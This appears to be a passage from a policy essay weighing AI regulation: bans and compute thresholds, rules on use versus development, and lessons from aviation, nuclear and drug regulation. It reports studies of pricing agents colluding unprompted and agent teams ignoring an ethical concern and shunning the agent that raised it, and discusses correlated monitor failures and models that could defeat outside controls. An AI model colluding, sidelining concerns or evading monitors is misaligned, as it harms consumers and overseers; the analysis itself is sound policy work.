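TsviBT was asking for the most forceful way to express a society's decision to stop, not for a rule that works purely by its wording. Most researchers want to publish their work and be respected for it, so even a vague law would slow AGI research down. Laws against hacking don't stop all hacking, but presumably fewer students break into their school's grade database than would without those laws. A company called Let's Build A Nuclear Bomb would probably attract the police well before it bought any uranium. These are good arguments that a vague ban would reduce the risk, but not that it would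 be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

A lawyer who works in Tokyo gave a better example in the discussion of the LessWrong essay. Japan's tax authority deliberately keeps its limits vague and is more willing than Western ones to penalise companies that obey the text of the law while defeating its purpose. It also publishes answers to companies' questions, though a company that exploits them in bad faith can't rely on them. An AI regulator could do the same. Developers would describe a planned model and get an answer before training it, so they could follow even a vague ban. But an AI regulator can't yet tell which training plans are dangerous, while tax officials can work out how much tax a scheme avoids.

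Weak penalties are another concern in the essay. The EU's AI Act already bans some AI, such as manipulative systems and social scoring, but it punishes violations with fines, which a rich company might treat as a cost of doing business. Sanders and Casar would send offenders to prison and impose a "corporate death penalty" on companies. That would give companies a strong reason to stay well within the law, but they would still have to guess what it prohibits.

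### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's draft avoids asking whether a given system is superintelligent. It limits the things developers need to build one, and keeps the limits until someone can do so safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that applied four main restrictions:

- **Training:** Nobody could use more than 10^24 operations to train a new model, or more than 10^23 to train an existing one further. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need advance notice and monitoring.
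- **Chips:** Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors would have to be in a registered facility that inspectors could monitor. The coalition would also track the production of new chips.
- **Research:** Countries would ban work that brings superintelligence closer, such as much more efficient training methods, and work that would make the treaty harder to verify, such as ways to train large models on scattered computers.
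- **Verification:** Inspectors would check where chips are and what they are doing. To enforce the research ban, countries would also rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services.

The limits on training and chips are meant to work together. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a developer might get 40% of that in practice. Sixteen of them would do 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second and take about five years to reach 10^24 operations. Breaking the training limit outside the registered facilities would therefore be very slow.

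Better methods would quickly change this. If the computation needed for a given ability fell threefold every year, work that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 4 × 10^21 after five years. Sixteen chips could do that in a week. An international technical body could lower the limits as methods improved, but eventually it would have to restrict computers that ordinary people own.

The treaty therefore depends heavily on its research ban. If the ban slowed progress to 20% a year, the same 16 chips would still need about two years of continuous work after five years of progress, so the coalition's limits would stay manageable for much longer. But the research ban is the hardest part of the treaty to follow and check. A mathematician who finds a faster way to solve large systems of equations may not know that her result also speeds up training. Algorithm research is also harder for inspectors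 to detect than a building full of chips, because it may need only a few people and a whiteboard.

If everyone fully complied with the draft treaty, people could keep using existing models and train small ones. The draft also allows exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars where officials consider the work safe. But no one would make new frontier models. People could still misuse the existing ones, so the treaty protects much better against loss of control than against cyberattacks or biological weapons.

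MIRI, which published the draft treaty in November 2025, believes it would be enough to hold off superintelligence if countries adopted it immediately, but that new methods could weaken it. Developers have since built models such as Astra, which could keep running under the treaty, so countries that adopted it now would start closer to superintelligence than MIRI assumed. The treaty still has the best claim to being sufficient of any proposed ban, mainly because it would stop AI development far below the level of capability that anyone fears.

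### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, wants to keep more of the benefits. He argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (doing many kinds of task) and high intelligence. He proposes light rules for systems with one of these properties, stricter rules for those with two, and the strictest for those with all three, whose developers would have to justify their safety plans in advance.

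Under this proposal, companies could still build narrow systems that are highly intelligent, such as a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, or autonomous, such as a self-driving car. They could also build a very capable general assistant that waits for a person to approve every step. Together these could provide a large share of the benefits people hope to get from AI.

Aguirre adds a limit of 10^27 operations for training and 10^20 operations a second for running a system. Developers could go beyond them only if countries agreed to raise them. The proposed limits on training differ enormously, as shown by how long a data centre with 100,000 H100s would take to reach each one at the same 40% efficiency:

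| Proposal | Training limit | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^24 | 7 hours |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | 10^25 | 3 days |
| Aguirre's limit | 10^27 | 9½ months |

Aguirre's limit is a thousand times higher than MIRI's, so his proposal depends much more on the rules about autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is the easiest of the three to add afterwards. A programmer can turn an assistant into an agent with a short program that feeds each answer back into the model and carries out the next step. A developer could therefore comply by selling an intelligent and general assistant, which a customer could then make autonomous.

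To prevent this, the law could judge a model by the most autonomous system that anyone could build from it. Almost every capable general model would then have all three properties, and the proposal would lose much of its appeal. The law could instead forbid customers from adding autonomy, but developers would then have to monitor how people use their models, and the rule would fail once someone published the weights.

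### Objections to a ban

The most common objection is that a ban gives up too much. MIRI concedes that its treaty would sacrifice useful abilities and hurt industry and financial markets. A ban could be sufficient and still not be worth it, and whether it is worth it depends largely on estimates that nobody can check. If superintelligence would save 10 million lives a year, a ten-year delay would mean 100 million more deaths, or 1.25% of the world's population. If building it now had more than a 1.25% chance of killing everyone, and waiting removed the danger, the delay would still save more lives on average. People who put the danger at one in a million and people who put it at one in ten will therefore disagree about a ban even if they agree on everything else.

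Critics of a national ban also argue that rivals will continue AI development. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Roll Call reports that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between the American and Chinese presidents.

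This objection is about who the ban binds and whether anyone can enforce it. The objection would disappear if every country adopted and obeyed the ban. But an American law binds only people under American jurisdiction, so even perfect obedience to it wouldn't protect Americans from a superintelligence built elsewhere. The sponsors accept this, and their bill directs the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements. The Los Angeles Times reports that Sanders compares the task to the nuclear treaty Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. ControlAI also presents its British bill as a first step towards an international agreement.

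A government that can inspect every large data centre and question researchers could abuse those powers. MIRI admits that its treaty creates some routes to authoritarian rule, though it considers the present course riskier. Courts and narrow mandates could limit this. The risk of abuse is mostly another drawback of a ban, but the ban would also be insufficient if the governments enforcing it exempted their own military laboratories, because military control wouldn't make a superintelligence safe.

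A ban might not be enough if AI progress stops depending on large amounts of computation. Limits on chips and training runs work only while building superintelligence requires many chips and large training runs. If someone discovered a method that needed neither, everyone could obey the limits and still end up with a superintelligence. Supporters can reply that a research ban makes such a discovery less likely and that the limits can be lowered over time. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on guesses about how much computation superintelligence would need, and nobody can calculate the minimum.

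## Can rules on development alone prevent harm that depends on use?

Even under a ban on new frontier models, people could misuse existing ones. They could also misuse models built under milder rules that bind only developers. Some critics conclude that these rules have the wrong target, because a model's safety depends on how people use it.

*AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, illustrates this with phishing emails, which trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. A typical one mentions an urgent project deadline and asks the reader to open a document. The text is harmless without the malicious attachment, which the model has no access to. A model that never wrote phishing emails would therefore have to refuse to write ordinary work emails too. Better alignment wouldn't solve this, because the model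 lacks the information to distinguish the two.

The essay makes the same point about disinformation. Someone can ask a model for accurate summaries of real news stories, then add misleading context.

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, a critique of the *Frontier AI Regulation* paper, Howard (2023) compares a general model to a general-purpose computer. Nobody can build a computer that works normally but can't be used to send a blackmail threat. In Howard's view, the only way to prevent misuse of a general model is to stop people from using it directly and offer them a restricted service instead.

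Both arguments are strongest for harm that looks like ordinary work. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some content, such as child sexual abuse material, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model can refuse to produce it without knowing the context. They also write that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be sure of never helping a bioterrorist. But a rule can reduce that risk without eliminating it, for instance by requiring models to refuse only the most dangerous questions. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, reasonably concludes that some precautions belong in the model and others in the product or the setting where people use it.

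### Who finds the flaw first

A company that maintains a browser wants to use GPT-6 Astra to find unknown flaws and repair them, while a criminal wants to use it to find those flaws and break in. Both could give the model the same code and the same instruction.

Imagine that a million computers run a program with a serious flaw. The maintainer needs 30 days with the model to find the flaw and release a fix, and half of the remaining computers then install the fix every ten days. If attackers get the model on the same day as the maintainer, all million computers are exposed for 30 days, which makes 30 million computer-days. The exposure after the fix comes out is:

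1,000,000 × 10 / ln 2 ≈ 14.4 million computer-days

The table compares the total with what happens if the maintainer gets the model earlier or if everyone works faster.

| Maintainer's head start | Time to release a fix | Time for half of computers to install it | Exposure in computer-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 days | 10 days | 44 million |
| None | 5 days | 5 days | 12 million |
| 60 days | 30 days | 10 days | 1.8 million |
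| 60 days | 5 days | 5 days | 3,500 |

The model is identical in every row, so a regulator could not determine which row applies by testing the model. The rows are simplified, since a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and some computers never get updates. A law could require developers to give maintainers a head start, but other people would still have to write and install the fixes.

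In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor judged that openly available models added little to the existing risk of attackers finding flaws. Astra's results make that judgement out of date for the best models. Narayanan and Kapoor's method still makes sense, because the risk a model adds depends on what attackers can already do and which defences exist.

### Misuse by customers and thieves

Even if developers fully followed a strict rule on training and testing, customers could still misuse a model. In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. This is good evidence that models can help with fraud, but not of how much fraud they cause.

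The evidence on mass killing is less clear. The essay argues that information on pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading the pathogen. That argument looks too confident now that several developers can't rule out that their models could help novices, but nobody has measured how much the newest models help.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can look for misuse afterwards. This is easier than judging each request as it arrives, because investigators may have hundreds of requests from the same account to examine and can work backwards from a real attack. If the company publishes the weights, it can no longer do this, and anyone can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

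A development rule could forbid companies from publishing model weights. Howard answers that weights are just numbers, which a thief can copy and share for free. A developer could comply with every security requirement and still have its model stolen by a bribed employee or a foreign intelligence service, unless the law required security that nobody could breach.

### Many acceptable systems, one bad result

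*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways in which groups of AI agents can fail. Agents that share a goal may coordinate badly, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that should compete may collude. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds that assistants acting sensibly for their own users can produce a poor result for everyone. For example, if every assistant booked three restaurant tables to keep its user's options open, restaurants would be fully booked but many of their tables would go unused.

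The best evidence is on price collusion. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) simulated two firms that each left pricing to a separate AI agent. The agents saw past prices but had no other way to communicate. They were told to maximise long-term profit, with no suggestion of colluding, yet prices quickly rose above the competitive level. When the instructions stressed long-term profit again, the firms' profits came close to monopoly levels. An agent also set higher prices after the researchers inserted a passage about avoiding price wars into its reasoning. The results held with the newer model GPT-5.2.

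This was a laboratory experiment, but something similar has happened in a real market with older pricing software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) studied German petrol stations and found that where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted the software. Assad's working paper reported a rise of 28%. A regulator who tested one station's software against an ordinary competitor would probably have found nothing wrong.

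A breach of competition law generally requires an agreement, so firms may lawfully keep prices high if their algorithms never communicate, according to *Learning to Charge More* (2025). *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that researchers still dispute how large the problem is in other markets.

Agents can also behave worse when they work as a team. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 business tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The teams got better business results but followed less closely the principles Anthropic had trained the model to follow. Agents with narrow jobs overlooked ethical problems, and when a team member raised one, others ignored the concern and stopped emailing that agent.

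A better model sometimes helped. On an ethics scale from 0 to 1, the teams' disadvantage fell with Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.48 to about 0.05 in consultancy work and from 0.15 to 0.01 in designing a treatment policy for hospital patients, but it stayed at 0.14 in recommending news articles. OpenAI's models mostly showed no disadvantage for teams.

A development rule could require companies to test their models in teams, which would catch some of these problems. But customers can combine models from several companies, and 20 models can form 15,504 teams of five, even before anyone varies the instructions. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that most of the risks they describe have not yet emerged. The evidence that interacting systems could cause a catastrophe is much weaker than the fairly strong evidence that they can raise the price of petrol.

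### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Governments and companies now depend on people as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people influence even where they can't vote, because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd and workers can strike.

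If AI did most of this work better and more cheaply, a company that kept its human staff would lose business, and a state that kept human officials and soldiers might fall behind its rivals. Each replacement would be reasonable on its own, but together they could leave a government that no longer needed its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to the public because they don't depend on its taxes.

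Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would leave people financially dependent on a state that needed very little from them. If the state later cut the payments, they would have few ways to resist.

The argument rests on plausible mechanisms and historical comparisons, not measurements. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect data from 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowering the user seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, for uncertain reasons. Users rated these conversations above average. The study shows that some people hand personal decisions to AI and like doing so, but it can't show that humanity is losing influence over its institutions.

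Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include the pressures that reinforce the trend but leave out those that would oppose it. People who lose their jobs and influence are likely to organise, and the conflict could stop or reverse the process. This is a good reason to doubt that the outcome is inevitable, but resistance would have to come early, while governments still needed people's cooperation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that delegating decisions to AI would be disastrous if people permanently lost the means of taking them back, but isn't dangerous in itself.

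Strict development rules could even increase one of the risks that depend on use. If only a few licensed companies are allowed to build the best models, their staff and owners have unrestricted access while everyone else gets a limited service. Howard fears that such groups could become more powerful than any state. That is speculative, but the risk grows with the power of the models and doesn't require any company to break the rule.

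### Rules on use, liability and defences

Howard's alternative is to "regulate usage, not development". Combined with the proposals of Narayanan and Kapoor and of Hammond and colleagues, the programme has four main parts:

- **Use:** AI in high-risk work such as medicine would face stricter rules. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need an audit first.
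- **Monitoring:** Any company that hosts a model for others, whether or not its weights are public, would have to look for misuse and report it.
- **Liability:** People who do harm with AI would pay for it. The toolmaker would pay only if it had been negligent or had clearly contributed.
- **Protection of targets:** Email filters would block malicious links, laboratories would secure machines that print DNA, and exchanges would halt trading when prices moved too sharply.

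Supporters expect more from these measures than from rules on training because the people applying them have information the model lacks. For example, an email filter can check the attachment. It also works against messages from foreign models, stolen models and human fraudsters, so nobody has to define a frontier model to use it. Howard thinks securing every DNA printer would be a big job, but a much smaller and less intrusive one than policing the world's computers. Some defences are worth having regardless of the risk from AI. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that better ventilation in buildings would protect people from existing viruses as well as engineered ones.

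We learn less by assuming full compliance when a rule governs use rather than development. Killing people with a virus is already illegal, and if everyone obeyed that law, nobody would misuse a virus in this way. The useful rules are those that bind people who are likely to obey, such as software companies, hosting firms and makers of DNA. If they all complied, criminals would have fewer opportunities, but the size of the reduction would depend on the defence. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, while a vaccine against a new virus takes months to develop and distribute.

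Liability has gaps too. Hammond and colleagues explain that if neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or should have expected it, the law may hold neither of them responsible. If several parties are responsible, courts can let the victim claim the full amount from any one of them. This helps only if that party can pay, and no company could pay for millions of deaths.

Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that defences outside the model shift the burden to everyone else. For instance, people must learn to doubt realistic videos, while developers keep the profits from the tools that make them.

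### Harm before anyone uses the product

Howard's case against development rules relies on the claim that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity", because a model does nothing until someone uses it. This was a reasonable view in 2023, when most training consisted of predicting text. Developers now train and test agents by letting them run programs and work on networks. The attack on Hugging Face began in such a test, with no customer involved, so a rule on customers would not have prevented it.

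Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, criticized many proposed policies for ignoring the practical difficulties of creating powerful AI safely. A legislature could close this gap by counting every training run and internal test as a use, but the rule on use would then also be a rule on development.

Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this objection because they limit their argument mainly to misuse and say it applies less strongly to accidents. Society's defences would also help against a system acting on its own, since well-maintained servers are harder for any attacker to break into. But the developer's own computers would be exposed first, and a very capable system would need to find only one weak target.

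### Which harms need other laws

If "safe" means that humans stay in control of each AI system, a development rule could be enough in principle, because developers can act before the danger begins. The rule would have to require a reliable method of alignment, which nobody has, or stop development well short of dangerous capabilities.

If "safe" means that nobody uses AI for mass killing, a development rule could be enough only if it kept dangerous abilities out of every model or kept the models away from anyone who might misuse them. Biologists and software maintainers would then lose abilities they need for legitimate work. A law that lets them keep those abilities has to rely partly on monitoring customers, securing DNA printers and repairing software.

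Collusion between pricing agents calls for changes to competition law. *Learning to Charge More* discusses a proposal to ban pricing strategies that punish a rival for cutting prices, even without an agreement to use them. But the paper finds that algorithms can keep prices high without such punishments, so the ban would miss some cases.

Preventing humans from gradually losing influence to AI would involve tax, employment and constitutional law. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments start by measuring the loss, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. They admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it, so legislators don't yet know what such laws should require.

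## How did other industries arrive at safety rules that work?

Passenger aircraft, nuclear reactors and medicines can all kill people, and each now has safety rules that work well when companies follow them. Regulators developed these rules over decades as engineers and doctors learned how the products failed, and often acted only after people had died.

### Aircraft

Since 1970 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, has required the worst failures in large aircraft to be extremely rare. An older version of its rule, reproduced on the regulations website CustomsMobile, required any failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing to be "extremely improbable". European guidance sets the limit for this at an average chance of one in a billion (10^-9) per flight hour, according to the aviation training firm Sassofia (2024). American guidance uses the same figure.

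The number started from accident records. Large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures in their systems caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per ten million hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the next step. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 kinds of failure that could cause a fatal accident, so each kind gets a hundredth of the total:

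10^-7 / 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need three billion hours of flight without such a failure to confirm this figure by testing. Instead, engineers measure how often individual parts fail and use those rates to calculate the chance of such a failure. Suppose an aircraft has two independent valves, either of which can keep it under control, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. The chance that both fail in the same hour is 10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10, which meets the limit.

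The risk is higher if one valve can fail without anyone noticing. If mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, a failure goes unnoticed for 500 hours on average, so there is about a 0.5% chance that the valve is already broken on any given flight. The risk of losing both valves is then 0.005 × 10^-5 = 5 × 10^-8 per hour, or 50 times the limit. To meet the limit, mechanics would have to check the valve every 20 hours. Hidden failures like this one have contributed to accidents, and the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) now requires manufacturers to limit the risk of a hidden failure combining with another failure and to specify the necessary maintenance.

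Regulators don't rely only on calculated failure probabilities, because the calculation can leave out a kind of failure. FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) told manufacturers to assume that any single part could fail, however unlikely that was, and to make sure the aircraft could still land safely. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) exempts some evacuation equipment from the general analysis because too many things can lead to an evacuation for anyone to calculate the probabilities. The FAA instead requires particular design features or reliability tests for this equipment. An AI law could also require particular features, but nobody knows which ones make a very capable model safe.

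### Reactors

According to *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), American nuclear regulation began with concrete rules from the regulator's own experts. For example, if a reactor loses its coolant, the metal around the fuel must stay below 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C), because hotter metal reacts quickly with steam and becomes brittle. Designers can follow this rule, and inspectors can check their calculations.

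The Nuclear Regulatory Commission didn't publish the first full estimate of the total risk until 1975, almost 20 years after the first American commercial reactor opened. It now uses a benchmark of one core damage event per 10,000 years of running a reactor (10^-4 per reactor-year). The benchmark guides its decisions but isn't a legal limit.

The world's commercial reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so at the benchmark rate about two should have suffered severe core damage. Five did, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The comparison is crude because many of those years involved older designs or other countries' rules. It still shows that the benchmark is roughly the right size, but nobody could do even a crude check like this for frontier AI.

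During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, operators did not realize that a valve was stuck open. The accident destroyed a reactor, but the industry and its regulator were still able to learn from it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission afterward changed its requirements for training and control rooms.

### Medicines

A company that wants to sell a new drug has to show in a series of trials that it works and that its benefits outweigh its risks, rather than meet a single numerical limit. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes how Phase I trials test for toxic effects in healthy people, while Phases II and III test safety and effectiveness in patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can then refuse to approve the drug.

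The FDA's powers grew in stages. Under a 1906 law, the government could inspect most medicines and remove them only after they went on sale. Congress required review before sale in 1938, after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, Congress also required proof that drugs were effective. Carpenter and Ezell stress that these reforms also depended on advances in pharmacology and statistics. Congress could not have required modern clinical trials in 1906, because nobody had worked out how to run them.

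Drug regulators now know where to look for most dangers. Many medicines strain the liver, for instance, so researchers have standard ways to measure liver damage and estimate how likely it is. Trials are also large enough to reveal fairly common side effects, and monitoring after approval can catch rarer ones.

### What frontier AI has in common with them

Several people have proposed an "FDA for AI", which would make developers test their models and let a regulator refuse approval. Carpenter and Ezell set out the conditions that make this kind of regulation work for medicines and ask whether frontier AI meets them.

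| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | One molecule, the same for every patient | A model that developers and customers keep changing |
| Known developers | Companies register a drug before human trials | A few large companies, perhaps more as costs fall |
| Measurable risks | Known harms that researchers can count | Fairly good tests of some abilities, but no way to calculate the risk of catastrophe |
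| Visible testing | The regulator follows the trials | Much of the testing happens inside the company |
| Visible development | Selling an unapproved drug in secret is hard | Large training runs need data centres, but later changes may not |

If every developer complied fully, secret training runs and hidden test results would no longer be a problem, but the regulator would still have to define the product and measure its risk. Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of large samples and well-defined risks perhaps the most important obstacle. They don't call it permanent, and tests of some abilities have improved since 2024, but it remains for catastrophic risks.

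A safety test can miss the danger even when companies take it as required. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators ran stress tests to check whether firms could survive bad conditions, but the tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Testers who try to provoke harmful behaviour in AI models are also limited to scenarios somebody has thought of.

The calculation for the two valves doesn't apply to AI either, because it assumes that parts fail independently. If two independent monitors each miss one dangerous action in 1,000, together they miss only one in a million. But if the monitors are copies of one model and fail on the same inputs, together they still miss one in 1,000. Engineers can test how independent two monitors are on known attacks, but a very capable system may find a new attack that defeats both.

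Drugs that fail in trials mostly go unused, but someone could steal an unapproved AI model, or its developer could use it internally. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need a regulator's approval for large training runs as well as releases.

### Principles first, rules later

Other industries took decades to learn what to require, so perhaps an AI law should change as knowledge grows. Schuett and colleagues propose starting with broad principles, such as that developers must reduce risks "to an acceptable level", and replacing them with specific rules as good practices emerge. Meanwhile, regulators would watch developers closely, possibly by working permanently in their offices, and correct inadequate precautions.

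They worked through nine safety practices from a British government list and judged how specific a law on each could be today:

- **Specific:** reporting information about models and incidents, labelling AI-generated material, and letting outsiders report ordinary software flaws. Other industries have standards that a regulator could adapt, or the regulator already knows what to ask for.
- **In between:** protecting models from theft. National security experts know a lot about this, but some attacks on AI systems are new.
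- **Broad for now:** testing for dangerous abilities, deciding what to do when a model has them, preventing misuse, removing dangerous training data, and researching AI risks. Experts don't yet agree on how to do these well.

This ordering is sensible, but the practices that would do most to prevent a catastrophe are mainly in the last group. Safety in the early years would therefore depend on the broad principle, which is an outcome standard and leaves developers unsure what they must do.

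Schuett and colleagues answer that regulators can more easily judge a company's precautions than write detailed rules for them. This is probably true of a poorly protected computer network, but nobody can yet judge whether a very capable model has hidden objectives. Regulators would also need skilled staff, and *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) reports that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs take government jobs.

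The plan also requires someone to do the research. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. If the law set firm deadlines, full compliance would ensure that the research was done on time, but a deadline can't guarantee that researchers find an answer.

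A changing rule can replace a fixed one if each version is good enough for the models that exist while it applies. Each version is much easier to write than a fixed rule because it doesn't have to work for every future system. But the next version has to take effect before there are models for which the current one isn't good enough.

### If-then duties

A legislature can prepare for some changes in advance with an if-then duty, which requires certain safeguards once a model reaches a certain ability. Several companies' safety frameworks already work this way, and 16 companies promised to adopt similar policies at a summit in Seoul in 2024. A statutory version for cyberattacks might have four parts:

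1. The law names an ability, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help.
2. The developer tests for early signs of it at set intervals during training.
3. If the signs appear, the developer isolates the model, strengthens the protection of its weights and limits who can use it.
4. If those safeguards aren't ready, training and use stop until they are.

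Legislators can agree on this duty even if they disagree about whether or when such models will arrive, because developers have to do little more than run the tests until the signs appear. The safeguards also apply to any model with the ability, even one trained with little computation, but the law still needs a way to decide which developers must test.

The warning has to come early enough. Suppose a measured ability doubles every four months, the developer tests every two months, and the safeguards take eight months to build. Ten months could pass between the first signs and the finished safeguards, and in that time the ability could grow by a factor of:

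2^(10/4) ≈ 5.7

The law would therefore have to set the trigger at about 18% of the dangerous level. If it made developers build the safeguards beforehand, only the two months between tests would matter, and it could set the trigger at about 71%. Real abilities don't grow this smoothly and testers can miss them, so the law should leave a larger margin in both cases.

An if-then duty works only for abilities that somebody has listed and safeguards that somebody knows how to build. Nobody yet knows how to build a safeguard for a model that could defeat all outside controls, so for such a model the duty would amount to a pause.

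### How long rules take

The FAA's rule on hidden failures shows how slowly safety rules can be updated. In the 1990s, several working groups studied the problem and gave inconsistent advice. The FAA asked for a common standard in 2006, and a new group delivered one in May 2010. European regulators adopted it in January 2020. The FAA proposed its own rule in December 2022 and issued the final version in August 2024, 18 years after it had asked for a common standard.

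Parts of the rule took even longer. Two Boeing 737s crashed in 1991 and 1994, probably because of rudder faults. In 1999, accident investigators recommended a reliable backup for the rudder controls, and the FAA cites that recommendation among its reasons for the 2024 rule. Official guidance on the rules was slow too. The FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982) was the first to explain the 1970 probability terms, and the 1988 version stayed in place for 36 years.

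AI laws have moved faster. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026. The original proposal had no specific duties for such models, so legislators added them during negotiations. If the computation needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, it would have fallen about 350-fold between the proposal and the first possible fines.

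Just under two years passed between February 2024, when SB 1047 was introduced in California, and January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. OpenAI had just released o1 when the governor vetoed SB 1047. Two years later, Astra could break into hardened operating systems, and the first Illinois audits were still more than a year away.

A legislature can save time by letting an agency fill in the details. Schuett and colleagues note that statutes usually take longest to change, and that voluntary standards can also be slow when many parties must agree. But a new agency takes time to set up. Guha and colleagues estimate that a licensing system for AI would take months, if not years, to start.

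### Can regulation make AI more dangerous?

An outdated rule can do harm by taking time away from safety work. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes a fictional safety engineer who can't get her company's model approved because it has become slightly worse at recognising people with facial tattoos or partly shaved heads. She has spent two months looking for dangerous abilities instead of fixing that problem, so her manager orders her to work only on the approval or lose her job. The company then stops looking for the danger that worries her most, even though everyone is obeying the law.

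In another scene, a small laboratory wants computing power for a harmless experiment on how models work inside. The regulator refuses, while large AI companies and defence contractors get approval easily because officials designed the forms with them in mind. Both scenes are invented, but nobody would have to break a rule for either to happen.

Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, argues more broadly that governments will neglect a long-term danger to the whole world because they care most about the next election, their own territory and military competition. He points to nuclear technology, where governments restricted civilian power while building enormous arsenals. He also mentions a major American environmental law that now hinders clean energy because it exempts some oil and gas projects but not solar or wind farms.

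Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that supporters of regulation already know it often goes wrong, but think the world would be in even more danger without it. He doesn't want more regulation in general, but at a minimum he would require companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do and publish their reasons for believing that these systems have the intended goals.

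The AI researcher Richard Ngo rejected the argument that a risky policy is worth trying because the alternative looks hopeless. He argued that if the pessimists are wrong about the danger, a drastic policy could do great damage for nothing. He thinks rules strict enough to reassure people who put the chance of disaster above 80% could lead to totalitarian government, or put governments in charge of alignment when companies would do it better. Kokotajlo compared his own view to operating on a patient who will probably die without surgery.

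Ngo is right that a high estimate of the danger doesn't make every rule worthwhile. But his objection is weak against a duty to publish test results, which gives the government hardly any control over development, and much stronger against licences, state-run projects and bans. Tabarrok's examples are good evidence that governments write bad rules, which is a reason to draft carefully, but they don't show that no good rule exists.

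Legislators can reduce the risk of harmful rules in three ways. One is a safe harbour, which protects a company from penalties if it meets stated conditions. A law could protect a safety team that replaces an official test with a better one, as long as the team tells the regulator and publishes its reasons. The FAA does something similar. Its guidance describes an acceptable way to comply, but manufacturers can propose others, and the agency can ask for more evidence if it learns that following the guidance isn't enough. Under such a law, the engineer in the story could propose her own tests, and the regulator could ask for more evidence even if the AI passed the old ones.

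A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The clause would get rid of outdated tests, but it could also remove a useful protection if legislators are too busy or divided to renew it. It would be safer to let each detailed test expire while keeping the general duty to look for dangerous abilities.

Agencies can also respond to individual cases. When a new aircraft design raised problems that the old rules didn't cover, the FAA imposed special conditions on that design, which kept the rules workable during the long delay. An AI agency could do the same for a model with an unexpected ability. It would need to be required to explain its decisions and let companies appeal them, because officials could use the same power to favour some firms or block harmless research.

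### When the first failure is permanent

All of these methods assume that someone can correct the rule after it fails. Carpenter and Ezell warn that the most severe AI risks "may create conditions from which it is hard to escape". If people permanently lost control of an AI system, they couldn't investigate what happened and write a better rule.

Smaller failures may come first. Suppose, for illustration, that each serious AI failure has a 10% chance of being irreversible, independently of the others, and that regulators need to learn from five failures before their rule works. The chance that the first five are all recoverable is:

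0.9^5 ≈ 59%

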